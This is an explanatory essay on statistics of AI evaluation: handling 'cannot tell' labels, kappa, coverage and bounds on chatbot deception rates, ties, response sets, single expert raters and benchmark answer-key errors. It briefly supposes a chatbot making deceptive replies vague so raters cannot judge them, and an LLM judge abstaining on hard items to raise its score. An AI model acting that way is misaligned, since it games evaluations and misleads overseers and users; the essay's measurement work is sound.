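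Random errors by the raters have a similar effect when deception is rare. In the earlier example with 50 deceptive replies in 1,000, a rater who mislabelled a random 10% reported a rate of 14%. A perfect judge would report 5%, but correcting its estimate with that rater's labels would raise it to 14%. On average, the correction gives the rate that the raters would have reported if they had labelled every reply.

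A larger calibration set of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. If the errors are random, calibrating against the majority vote of three such raters would reduce the 14% to about 7.5%. The 20% in the other example would not change, because those raters all make the same mistake.

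## What changes when "cannot tell" labels are discarded

The formulas for correcting a judge's count assume that every item has a "yes" or "no" label. But for 50 of the developer's 200 transcripts, Rater A, Rater B or both answered "cannot tell". The developer has to decide how to handle these transcripts before publishing a deception rate, and the results differ greatly depending on the choice.

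| Treatment of "cannot tell" | Transcripts used | Observed agreement | Kappa | Deception rate (same for both raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as a third label | 200 | 70% | 0.50 | 35%, with 15% undecided |
| Count it as "no" | 200 | 80% | 0.56 | 35% |
| Count it as "yes" | 200 | 80% | 0.60 | 50% |
| Drop every transcript that has it | 150 | 87% | 0.72 | 40% |

On Landis and Koch's scale, dropping the 50 transcripts turns "moderate" agreement into "substantial" agreement, although neither rater changed a single label.

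### Each treatment answers a different question

Rao and Callison-Burch argue that each of these ways of cleaning data estimates a different quantity, so they are not interchangeable. With three labels, kappa measures whether the raters agree on which replies are deceptive, which are clean and which they can't judge. If "cannot tell" counts as "no", kappa measures whether they agree on which replies they can positively identify as deceptive, which suits a team that acts only on confirmed cases. If transcripts that either rater labelled "cannot tell" are dropped, kappa measures how well the raters agree when both are willing to answer "yes" or "no".

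Counting "cannot tell" as "no" has two drawbacks. It gives the same score to a rater who admits doubt and a rater who confidently answers "no". The result also depends on how the developer words the question. If the form had asked whether each reply was honest, the unclear replies would have counted as deceptive. Kappa would then be 0.60 instead of 0.56, and the deception rate 50% instead of 35%.

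Rao and Callison-Burch analyze a table of 100 items labelled by a human and a judge. Kappa is 0.37 with three labels, 0.39 with "cannot tell" counted as "no", and 0.42 on the 70 items left after "cannot tell" labels are dropped. Dropping gives the highest kappa there and in the developer's example, but it can also lower kappa. Suppose two raters mark the same 50 of 200 transcripts "cannot tell". On the other 150 they agree 90 times and disagree 60 times, and each uses "yes" and "no" equally often. Kappa is 0.54 with three labels but only 0.20 after dropping, because dropping removes the 50 transcripts they agreed were unclear, and their agreement on the rest is only slightly better than chance.

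An LLM judge can improve its score by declining to answer. Suppose a judge has to label 100 replies and gets 80 right, including only 15 of the 30 hardest. If it instead answers "cannot tell" for those 30, it gets 65 of the remaining 70 right, or 93%, without being any better at detecting deception. Researchers who study systems that may decline to answer therefore report accuracy together with coverage, the share of items the system answered. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend the same for LLM judges. They point out that a kappa of 0.7 when the judge abstained on 40% of the items is not comparable with a kappa of 0.7 when it abstained on 5%. The 24 papers they surveyed almost never presented their handling of ties, refusals and "cannot tell" answers as a deliberate choice.

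### When dropping is harmless

Dropping unclear items doesn't bias an estimate if they resemble the rest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies are deceptive, and a logging fault cuts off a random 10% of the transcripts. Discarding those removes, on average, 20 deceptive replies and 80 clean ones, so the deception rate among the remaining 900 is still 20%. The smaller sample makes the estimate slightly less precise.

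Most unclear items, however, are unclear for a reason, such as a model misleading so skilfully that it leaves little evidence in the transcript. Suppose raters can't judge half of the 200 deceptive replies and 5% of the 800 clean ones. Discarding those leaves 100 deceptive and 760 clean replies, so the measured rate of deception is 11.6% instead of the true 20%, even though every remaining label is correct.

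A developer can sometimes correct for discarded labels if it knows what makes items unclear. Suppose raters can't judge 10% of 100 short transcripts and 50% of 100 long ones, and the true deception rates are 10% and 40%. Dropping the unclear transcripts leaves 29 deceptive replies out of 140, or 20.7%, when the true rate is 25%. If the unclear transcripts of each length resemble the clear ones of the same length, the developer can recover the 25% by estimating the two rates separately and averaging them in the original proportions. The developer can't confirm that assumption from the labels. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest checking whether abstentions are related to the difficulty of the item, the prompt, the criterion or the judge model, which can at least show when the assumption is wrong.

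Kappa has the same problem. Raters A and B agreed on 87% of the transcripts that both of them answered, but they might well have agreed less often on the other 50 without a "cannot tell" option. If they had agreed on half of those, with "yes" still making up 40% of their answers, kappa for all 200 transcripts would be about 0.53. Depending on how they answered those 50, it could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.80. The kappa of 0.72 is accurate for the transcripts that remain, but it is near the top of the possible range for all 200.

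Dropping transcripts also discards usable labels. One of the two raters had given a definite answer on 40 of the 50 dropped transcripts, and both answered "cannot tell" on only 10. The loss grows with the number of raters. If five raters each independently marked 15% of transcripts "cannot tell", dropping every transcript with such a label would remove 56% of them (1 − 0.85⁵).

### How exclusion can reverse a comparison

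Discarding "cannot tell" labels does more damage when a developer compares two models, because one model's replies may be harder to judge than the other's.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 50 | 20 |
| Clean | 150 | 80 |
| Unclear | 0 | 100 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Deception rate after dropping unclear replies | 25% | 20% |
| Rate if no unclear reply is deceptive | 25% | 10% |
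| Rate if every unclear reply is deceptive | 25% | 60% |

After dropping, Model Y looks more honest. But half of its replies are missing from that figure, and its true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60% even if all the definite labels are correct. These bounds require no assumption about the unclear replies:

lowest possible rate = deceptive / all replies

highest possible rate = (deceptive + unclear) / all replies

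The distance between the bounds equals the share of unclear replies, which is 1 minus the coverage. Here it is 50 percentage points, ten times the gap between the models. Labelling more transcripts of the same kind would not bring the bounds closer together, because about half of the new ones would also be unclear.

Few developers would believe that all or none of Model Y's 100 unclear replies are deceptive. The two models tie if 30 of them are. Dropping the unclear replies amounts to assuming that 20% are deceptive, the same share as among the clear ones. The ranking therefore changes if deception is at least one and a half times as common among the unclear replies as among the clear ones. A difference that large is plausible, and nothing in the 100 clear replies rules it out.

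Discarding "cannot tell" labels also rewards vague replies. If Model X reworded 30 of its 50 deceptive replies so that raters could no longer tell whether they were deceptive, its measured rate would fall from 25% (50 of 200) to 11.8% (20 of 170), but its users would be no better off.

The problem is smaller when researchers remove unclear questions before any model answers them. All models are then scored on the same questions, so none can gain from giving answers that are hard to judge. The comparison on those questions is fair, although the score doesn't measure performance on the removed ones. When raters discard unclear answers instead, each model is scored on a different set of questions.

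### Recent evaluations that set items aside

Discarding "cannot tell" labels sometimes has too small an effect to matter. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over hospital records, compared its reference verdicts with a clinician's on a sample of 75 cases. The verdicts matched on 64 of the 70 cases that had a defined label, or 91%, with a kappa of 0.87. Agreement across all 75 would have been 85% if the other five had all differed and 92% if they had all matched. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer-treatment decisions, also leaves "unsure" responses out of the kappa between clinicians and an automated scorer. Clinicians could choose "unsure" when an item gave them too little clinical context, so the items left out may well be the harder ones.

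In other evaluations, the result depends on how researchers treat unclear items. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduces VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. The researchers tested it on 552 patient-trial pairs, using labels from a panel of five LLM judges as the reference. They then asked one clinician to check 32 pairs, many of them chosen because VERDICT or a rival system disagreed with the panel.

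The clinician first judged the pairs without seeing the panel's labels and disagreed with 15 of them. After reading the panel's reasoning, the clinician changed 4 verdicts, kept 1 and called the other 10 ambiguous, meaning both answers were defensible. The researchers estimated kappa for the full set in two ways, weighting the 32 pairs to correct for the uneven sampling.

| Treatment of the 10 ambiguous pairs | Agreement on the 32 pairs | Estimated kappa for the full set | 95% interval |
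|---|---|---|---|
| Half agreement, half disagreement | 81% | 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.93 |
| Agreement | 97% | 0.97 | 0.89 to 1.00 |

The researchers treat 0.67 as the headline figure in the text but 0.97 as the headline figure in the results table. Counting the ambiguous pairs as disagreement would give 66% agreement on the 32 pairs. The researchers did not calculate this figure because the clinician had accepted the panel's answer as defensible in every ambiguous pair. Dropping those pairs would give 95% agreement (21 of the remaining 22), close to the lenient result.

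The lenient figure measures only how often an expert who has read the panel's reasoning rejects its answer as indefensible. The panel did well on this measure, but being defensible is a weak standard for labels used to rank systems. If both answers are defensible, a system that disagrees with the panel loses a point without having made a mistake. The clinician's first, independent verdicts matched the panel's on only 17 of the 32 pairs, though the sample deliberately included many difficult pairs.

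A filter meant for another purpose can also remove unclear items. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (Kim, Chng and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of questions about battlefield first aid, based on video footage. Two physicians and two medical students rated 120 candidate items. The researchers then removed items whose videos had become unavailable and items for which fewer than three of six AI models confirmed the labelled treatment. This left 88 items, and the published ratings cover only those.

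On these 88 items, each physician called 69% of the treatment labels correct, and Gwet's AC1 between them was 0.80. These items are the right sample for describing the quality of the released dataset, since users will never see the other 32, but not for judging how well the original labelling worked. Depending on the 32 missing items, a physician's acceptance rate for all 120 could be from 51% to 78%. It was probably below 69%, because both physicians accepted 22 of the 29 labels that all six models had confirmed but only 5 of the 12 that three models had confirmed. Labels with even less support from the models would probably have done no better.

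*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ambiguous cases and tests models on them separately. It measures whether a model can judge how urgently a patient needs care, on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to an emergency department. Five emergency physicians independently rated each case that needed a new label. They could choose one level, or a boundary label if two neighbouring levels were both defensible. Of the 667 cases they rated, 450 went into a consensus set and 217 into an ambiguous set. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.863 in the consensus set and 0.041 in the ambiguous set. The researchers had sorted the cases by how far the physicians' ratings differed, which made a large gap inevitable, so 0.863 does not measure the physicians' agreement on the task as a whole.

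Linzmayer and colleagues added 247 cases with existing labels to the consensus set and calculated accuracy on the 527 cases in it that had a single correct level, or 58% of the benchmark's 914 cases. For the ambiguous set, they asked each model for five answers per case and compared the spread of those answers with the spread of the physicians' judgements. No model matched the physicians closely, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated. Discarding the 217 ambiguous cases would have hidden this overconfidence.

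### Ties in pairwise comparisons

Raters choosing the better of two answers can often call a tie. A tie may mean that the rater couldn't decide, or that the rater judged the answers equally good, in which case dropping it discards a real result. Suppose two chatbots are compared 200 times, with 30 wins for the first, 20 for the second and 150 ties. The first chatbot's win rate is 60% if the ties are dropped, but 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win, which better reflects how similar the two are.

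In Norman and colleagues' study of 21 LLM judges, the judges' raw agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their kappa, probably because of ties. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues call the gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to the correction for chance. They describe MT-Bench as having three balanced labels (A, B and tie) and put chance agreement at about one third.

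But a chance level of one third would give a much higher kappa:

(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

At that level, chance correction accounts for only about 7.5 points of the 34-point gap. Across all 21 judges, it accounts for 7 to 11 points. To bring kappa down to 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 0.69, far above the level for three balanced labels and even above the 0.50 for two. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it.

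The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement only on pairs where the human had a preference. Their appendix describes raw agreement as "tie-excluded" and lists "tie" among the MT-Bench labels, but it does not specify whether kappa also excludes ties. If kappa includes them, every pair that the human called a tie and the judge did not counts as a disagreement, which lowers kappa for a judge that rarely calls ties.

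A fairly small number of ties would be enough to produce the reported kappa of 0.51. Suppose humans called 15.5% of the pairs ties, the judge never called one, and A and B were otherwise equally common. A judge that matched 84.9% of the human preferences would then match 71.7% of all the labels. Chance agreement would be about 42%, so kappa would be 0.51.

Two other results fit this explanation. RewardBench, another benchmark in the study, consists of pairs with one preferred and one rejected answer, so it has no human ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement there was 0.956, which with two balanced labels implies a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had almost identical raw agreement (0.843 and 0.845) but different kappas (0.440 and 0.486). If both measures covered the same pairs and the two answers were preferred about equally often, the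 kappas should have been almost identical too. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let others check this explanation.

The study's advice to report kappa next to raw agreement is still sound. But the 34 to 41 points are not a reliable measure of how much agreement is due to luck. Its rule of thumb that 85% agreement means a kappa of about 0.48 is also unreliable, since a judge with 85% agreement on RewardBench had a kappa of 0.68.

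### Forced choice and response sets

Many rating forms have no "cannot tell" option and require a single label for every item. This format, called forced choice, gives complete coverage but doesn't record which items were unclear.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what happens when an item has more than one reasonable label, which they call rating indeterminacy. For example, a chatbot might tell a customer that a product ranked ninth of forty is "one of the best on the market". Whether that is deceptive depends on how strictly one reads the definition, and a careful rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. Under forced choice, the rater must pick one, perhaps by flagging anything doubtful. An LLM judge that also finds both labels reasonable may pick the other. Their recorded labels then differ, even though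 both found the same labels reasonable.

This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 60 of 100 replies have one reasonable label, and the other 40 could reasonably be labelled either "yes" or "no". The human rater sees that both labels are reasonable for the 40 but, when forced to choose, answers "yes" for all of them. Judge P has the same view of every reply but, when forced to choose, answers "no" for those 40. Judge Q thinks only "yes" is reasonable for the 40, and it also mislabels 10 of the other 60.

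| | Agreement under forced choice | Same set of reasonable labels as the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Judge P | 60% | 100% |
| Judge Q | 90% | 50% |

Forced choice favours Judge Q, which makes real mistakes and doesn't notice ambiguity, over a judge that understands every reply as the rater does.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for response sets instead, in which each rater selects every label they consider reasonable. The team then compares these sets with the judge's. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, the judges chosen by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

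Response sets also show that the majority vote under forced choice can change even if no rater changes their mind. If all five raters consider "yes" reasonable for a reply, and four of them also consider "no" reasonable, the vote could be anything from 5–0 for "yes" to 4–1 for "no".

Response sets also give bounds on a rate. If "yes" is the only reasonable label for 20 of the 60 clear replies in the example, then 20% of the 100 replies are deceptive on the most lenient reasonable reading and 60% on the strictest. Under forced choice, the human rater would report 60% and Judge P would report 20%, and each figure would look precise. The range is more informative, but a team that has to block or allow each reply still needs a rule for the 40 that could go either way.

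A "cannot tell" label contains less information than a response set, especially on a longer scale. A physician torn between sending a patient to hospital now and tomorrow has ruled out home care, but a "cannot tell" label would omit this. AcuityBench's boundary labels preserve that information, because Linzmayer and colleagues counted each one as support for both neighbouring levels when they measured agreement. But a form that offers only response sets would record "yes or no" both for a rater who lacks the evidence to judge a transcript and for one who finds both readings defensible. A team that wants to know whether to improve its logs or its definition should therefore also ask raters for their reason.

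### The case for testing on clear items

Leaving ambiguous items out of some tests makes sense, because when experts are divided about a case, marking a model wrong for choosing the other side adds noise to its score. A physician who reviewed 20 of AcuityBench's most ambiguous cases agreed with the median of the original physicians' ratings on only 6. Readers could have learned very little about any model from its accuracy against that median.

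Including ambiguous cases can also hide differences between models. On the 527 clear cases, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the correct level 85.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 77.2%, a gap of 8.1 points. If the 217 ambiguous cases had been included, and both models had matched the physicians' median equally often on them, the gap would have been 5.7 points. Errors on clear cases are also easier to interpret, because a model that tells someone with an obvious emergency to wait a few weeks is wrong under any reasonable reading of the case.

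A score on clear items is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a model can handle clear-cut cases, but a poor measure of how it will do with real users, who don't filter their questions. In AcuityBench, physicians were divided on 133 of the 362 messages (37%) that came from an online medical forum. Forum messages make up 40% of the whole benchmark but 34% of the clear cases, and they were among the harder ones, with an average accuracy of 61% across models. Removing the ambiguous cases shifted the test slightly towards easier material.

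A more basic difficulty is that whether an item is "clear" depends on the instructions and the raters as well as the item. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, distinguishes two ways a task can leave an item without a single correct answer. The instruction may give too little context to show what the writer wanted, or it may rely on a concept such as "stereotype" without defining it well. In both cases, rewriting the task could make an ambiguous item clear without changing the item.

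In the VERDICT audit, the researchers traced the 10 ambiguous pairs to two readings of the eligibility rules. Patients' records often failed to mention something that a trial required. Read literally, the rules made such patients ineligible. The LLM panel treated the rules as a first screening and left the missing detail for a later visit. One more sentence in the instructions, saying which reading to use, could have settled most of these cases. Dropping the pairs as inherently unclear would have hidden a gap in the researchers' own rules.

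The choice of raters affects how many labels are discarded as much as the wording does. In the combat-care dataset, the two physicians marked 20% and 23% of the treatment labels "unclear", and the two medical students marked 3% and 1%. Discarding every item marked unclear would have removed at least a fifth of the items if the physicians were the raters, but very few if the students were. The students accepted 23 of the 30 labels that at least one physician had questioned.

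The physicians' doubts probably reflected real difficulties in the items. They mostly concerned partly visible scenes, similar-looking devices and steps that follow one another closely, which an inexperienced viewer could easily miss. Kim and colleagues also found that five AI models recognised the treatment in 79% of the items that both physicians accepted, but in 65% of those that both questioned. With so few items, the 95% interval for this difference runs from 0 to 28 points, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, it supports treating an expert's "cannot tell" as information about the item. A low rate of "cannot tell" labels also does not show that the items are clear, since the raters may not have noticed the difficulties.

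Filters based on AI models need extra care. Kim and colleagues kept only items that at least three of six models could recognise, and some of those six belong to the same families as the models they later tested. The filter was therefore more likely to remove items that models in those families tend to get wrong, which probably raised the published scores.

### Reporting coverage and bounds

The simplest safeguard is to publish the full three-by-three table of the raters' answers. A reader can then calculate every version of kappa in this example, including those the developer didn't choose. Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend reporting the rates of abstentions, ties and invalid outputs as results. A change in a judge's abstention rate is often an early sign that its prompt has become unstable or that the material has changed.

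Coverage should be reported separately for each model, because an overall figure can hide differences between models. Coverage for Models X and Y together is 75%, the same as for the 200 transcripts from Raters A and B, but it is 100% for one model and 50% for the other. Data can be missing because a rater could not judge a transcript, the software could not read a judge's reply or a model refused to answer. It also helps to report these causes separately, because each needs a different fix.

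For Model Y, a fair summary would be: "20% of the 100 replies that raters could judge were deceptive; coverage was 50%; the rate for all 200 replies is between 10% and 60%." These bounds apply to the 200 replies in the sample. To describe the chatbot's replies in general, the developer has to add sampling error at both ends, which widens the range to about 6% to 67%.

Such a wide range is accurate but not very useful, so the developer could add a narrower one by stating an assumption. If it assumes that unclear replies are between half and twice as likely to be deceptive as clear ones, then 10 to 40 of the 100 are deceptive, and the overall rate is between 15% and 30%. Model X's 25% falls inside that range, so the developer still cannot tell which model is more honest, even with this stronger assumption. Readers who doubt the assumption can use the wider bounds.

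The developer could narrow the range with much less guesswork by checking a random 30 of the 100 unclear replies against system logs or other records that the raters didn't have. If 12 turned out to be deceptive, the best estimate would be 40 deceptive replies among the 100, and (20 + 40) / 200 = 30% overall, with a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 37%. That would cut the uncertainty from 50 points to about 14, and Model Y would look slightly worse than Model X instead of better. The sample has to be random, because checking only the replies that were easiest to resolve would bring back the original problem on a smaller scale.

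## When one expert supplies all the labels

If the developer can afford only Rater A, there is no second set of labels, so the developer can't calculate kappa or estimate the label ceiling. Many teams choose to use only one rater.

### The case for a single expert

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers to evaluate AI products, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator". This person has the final say on whether an output is good. It might be a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. Colleagues can comment, but they don't vote.

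One reason to rely on a single expert is that a second would double the labelling work, and Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure that an LLM judge has to detect. Another is that experts know things they can't fully write down. Outsiders who follow the expert's rubric tend to label superficially, and Husain and Shankar warn that they may create more disagreements than they resolve. The expert's standard also changes as they read more examples, which Husain and Shankar call "criteria drift". A single expert can revise the standard without having to renegotiate it with a committee.

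Dorner and Hardt's theorem also supports using one label per item to rank two systems, but not if the labels systematically favour the worse system, as a single expert's might.

Husain and Shankar describe their advice as sharp opinions that work in most cases. They make an exception for large organisations that work across several fields or cultures, which may need several raters and should measure their agreement with kappa. Their advice also concerns tests of a company's own product, where the company can decide what counts as a good answer. If it adopts the expert's judgement as its standard, the expert can be inconsistent but not biased in the sense used here. When a public benchmark is used to claim that one model deceives people more than another, the claim relies on a standard that other people are supposed to share, so the expert's departures from that standard are errors.

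Chrome for Developers accepts a single expert as a quick way to start but warns that the judge will inherit that person's biases. It recommends three or more experts but calls two a good compromise on a small budget, because they can at least expose disagreements.

### When the expert's bias changes the ranking

Suppose a cardiologist labels two chatbots' answers to patients' questions. A panel of doctors and patients would fail answers that are medically correct but too technical for a patient to follow. The cardiologist understands these answers and passes them. The cardiologist and the panel agree on everything else.

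| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's pass rate | 60% | 70% |
| Correct but too technical (only the cardiologist passes these) | 30% | 5% |
| Cardiologist's pass rate | 90% | 75% |

The panel prefers Model Y by 10 points, but the cardiologist prefers Model X by 15. The cardiologist's score for each model is the panel's score plus the share of answers that only the cardiologist passes, and that share is 25 points higher for Model X.

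If technical answers made up 20% of each model's output, the cardiologist's scores would be 80% and 90%. Both would be too high, but the ranking and the gap would be right. If the cardiologist instead passed a random half of everything the panel failed, the scores would be 80% and 85%. The ranking would still be right, but the gap would be half as large. A lenient expert is therefore a serious problem for estimating a model's true pass rate, but distorts a comparison between models much less, provided the leniency benefits them about equally.

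Collecting more answers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The cardiologist's 15-point gap is already statistically significant with 100 answers from each model.

An overall agreement figure could also hide the problem. With equal numbers of answers from each model, the cardiologist and the panel agree on 82.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.57. Many published evaluations rely on labels with similar agreement. Separate figures for each model show the problem more clearly, with a kappa of 0.88 for Model Y but only 0.29 for Model X.

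### Evidence from search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have relied on single assessors for decades and have studied what happens when the assessor changes. Much of this work comes from TREC, a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Competing systems search the same documents for a set of topics, NIST pools their top results, and the person who invented each topic decides which of these are relevant. Even with one assessor per topic, a typical evaluation takes about six contractors two to four weeks.

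Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested this practice on 48 topics from TREC-4 and published the results in 2000 as *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. Two more assessors labelled a sample of the documents for each topic, and NIST counts 14 assessors across the experiment. Voorhees measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents both assessors called relevant divided by the number at least one of them did. Overlap with the original assessor was 0.42 for one set of new labels and 0.49 for the other.

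Those figures were probably too high. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reanalysed the data and found that the sample included about 91% of the documents that the original assessor had called relevant but only 14% of the rest. The sample therefore left out many documents that only a new assessor would have called relevant. The reanalysis estimates overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35 for the full pools.

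Even so, the rankings of the search systems hardly changed. Voorhees ranked the systems many times, each time with a different combination of the three assessors' labels. The average Kendall's tau between these rankings was 0.938, according to NIST. If there were no ties, an average of about 3% of system pairs changed order between two rankings. The systems' scores did change with the assessor. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides, Voorhees treats only the comparison between systems as meaningful.

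This result is reassuring for teams that rely on one expert, but their rankings would probably be less stable than TREC's, for two reasons. First, search systems often retrieve the same documents, so a wrong label usually affects several systems. Soboroff reports that in a later round, TREC-8, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document in the pool. Chatbots write their own answers, so a wrong label normally affects only one model. Second, TREC divides its topics among several people, so one assessor's odd habits affect only that person's topics, and other assessors' habits may offset them. An expert who labels an entire benchmark applies the same habits to every item.

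Some kinds of labelling error do disrupt search rankings. In a 2001 experiment, Soboroff and two colleagues chose documents at random from the pools and labelled them relevant. The best systems then looked like the worst. A later analysis found that the random labels rewarded systems for finding the same documents as other systems. The best systems had succeeded partly by finding relevant documents that the others missed.

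*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* also cites simulations in which "conservative" assessors, who accept too few documents, left the rankings stable, while "liberal" assessors, who accept too many, disrupted them. This may be because relevant documents are rare. About 8% of documents in the TREC-4 pools were relevant, so an assessor who wrongly accepted 5% of the others would add 4.6 irrelevant documents for every 8 relevant ones in the pool. The cardiologist's mistakes are also liberal.

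### How good can the best systems look?

Voorhees also used the assessors' disagreements to estimate a limit for search systems. Scoring one assessor's choices against another's gives precision and recall of about 65% each. Voorhees called this a practical upper bound on performance because it is "the level at which humans agree with one another".

*Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) disputes this limit, which resembles the mistaken belief that agreement between raters caps a system's score. Cormack and Grossman simulated a review of the TREC-4 documents in which software learned from one assessor's decisions and chose what that assessor read next. Measured against the original labels, the combined process had higher precision and recall than either of the two new assessors. They still expect scores near 100% to be hard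 to interpret, because a system cannot reproduce random flaws in the reference labels and can reproduce systematic flaws only if it has similar flaws itself.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment with modern search systems, some of which use LLMs to rank results. Eight researchers relabelled documents from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track, with two assigned to each of its 43 queries. The original assessors had used four grades of relevance, and the queries had no description of what the user wanted.

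Agreement was very low. Kappa between the original and new labels ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 with four grades, and from 0.28 to 0.31 when the grades were reduced to relevant or not. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about who was asking. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one rater imagined someone who wanted to know how a brother or sister's speech would be affected. The other rejected nearly every document, imagining a reader who already knew the medical terms and needed only the connection between the two conditions. Both readings are reasonable, and a single assessor would have recorded only one.

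The overall ranking of systems was again fairly stable. Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.90 when the labels mixed original and new assessors, and 0.88 when they came only from the new ones. A tau of 0.88 means that about 6% of system pairs switched order, roughly twice the share in Voorhees's study. Systems based on LLMs, or trained to imitate them, moved the most. Some that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a traditional keyword search fell significantly under the new labels.

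Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same test have fitted some systems to the original assessors' preferences. For the GPT-4o systems, they favour the explanation that these models are sensitive to the order in which they receive the documents. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Either way, a few systems can change rank a lot even when the average correlation between rankings is high, and those may be the systems a team most wants to compare.

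Parry and colleagues estimated how well a person would do on the same test by treating the new raters as a search engine. They sorted the documents by the raters' average grade and scored the resulting ranking against the original labels. It scored 0.81 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. The leading systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. Parry and colleagues suggest that any system above 0.81 may have learned the original assessors' interpretations.

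The figure is better treated as a warning sign than as a strict limit. Its margin of error is about 0.05, and it describes the average of two people. A system that predicted the typical reader's view more accurately than that average could score higher without copying anyone's quirks.

### An LLM as the only assessor

Some search researchers now want an LLM to replace the human assessor. Soboroff objects that an evaluation cannot show that a system is better than the answer key used to score it. If a system finds a relevant document that the key wrongly marks as irrelevant, it loses credit. When an LLM supplies the key, no system can score higher than that LLM, and newer, better models may score lower because their judgements differ from its own.

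The same argument applies to a human expert, as Soboroff acknowledges. But errors in an answer key don't reverse a ranking unless they favour the weaker system. Such errors are more likely when an LLM writes the key, because the same LLM, or a closely related one, may also be part of a system under test. That system would share many of the key's mistakes and receive credit for them.

LLM assessors also have biases. Soboroff cites a 2024 study by Alaofi and colleagues in which LLMs often accepted irrelevant passages that contained words from the query. This would favor systems that produce more such passages, just as the cardiologist's tolerance of technical language would favor systems that use more of it.

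Soboroff makes an exception for an LLM that has information the tested systems lack, for example because researchers trained it on human labels for the same topics. He also thinks an LLM could check for an assessor's mistakes, although a simple prompt such as "Did you mean 'relevant' instead?" could lead people to defer to the computer too easily.

### Expert-written answer keys

Many difficult AI benchmarks take their reference answers from the experts who wrote the questions. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, has 2,500 questions from specialists in many academic fields. Its reviewers did not have to fully verify an answer if it would take more than five minutes.

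In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. FutureHouse used an AI agent to search the literature for conflicts, and human experts checked a sample of its findings. One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The reference answer was oganesson, but scientists have made only a few atoms of it, and it may be neither a gas nor inert. In the exam organisers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

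The organisers probably raised the error rate by keeping only questions that leading models had failed, because a model that answers correctly will "fail" a question whose reference answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, all 50 faulty questions pass the filter along with 190 sound ones, so 21% of the final set is faulty.

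If 18% to 29% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that always answered correctly would score 71% to 82% on those questions. The audits' error rates do not show whether the wrong answers changed the models' ranking. To find out, researchers would have to rescore the models against corrected answers and check whether some had gained more than others from matching the errors.

### What one expert can check alone

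A single expert can measure their own test–retest consistency by labelling some items again after a break. Chrome for Developers recommends a blind check of a random 10% of the items a week later. The datasets in its guide contain 30 to 50 items, so the check would cover at most five, which is too few. An expert who changes a quarter of their labels would still give all five the same label again about 24% of the time. Relabelling all 50 would be more informative.

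In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues measured how often people contradict themselves. Sixteen online workers labelled 50 items for each of four language tasks, then labelled the same items again two weeks later.

| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
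| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Overall, different raters disagreed with each other on 33.3% of items, and individual raters disagreed with their own earlier labels on 25.8%. Most of the disagreement between raters could therefore have arisen even if they all had the same standards. The researchers chose items that earlier raters had disagreed about, so raters would probably be more consistent on ordinary items. Experts may also be more careful than online workers.

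The length of the break between two rounds of labeling matters because a rater may remember the earlier labels. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study of word matching in translations, where consistency fell steadily as the interval grew from one week to a month. If a rater labels the same items twice in one afternoon, the agreement between the two rounds may reflect memory more than consistent judgment.

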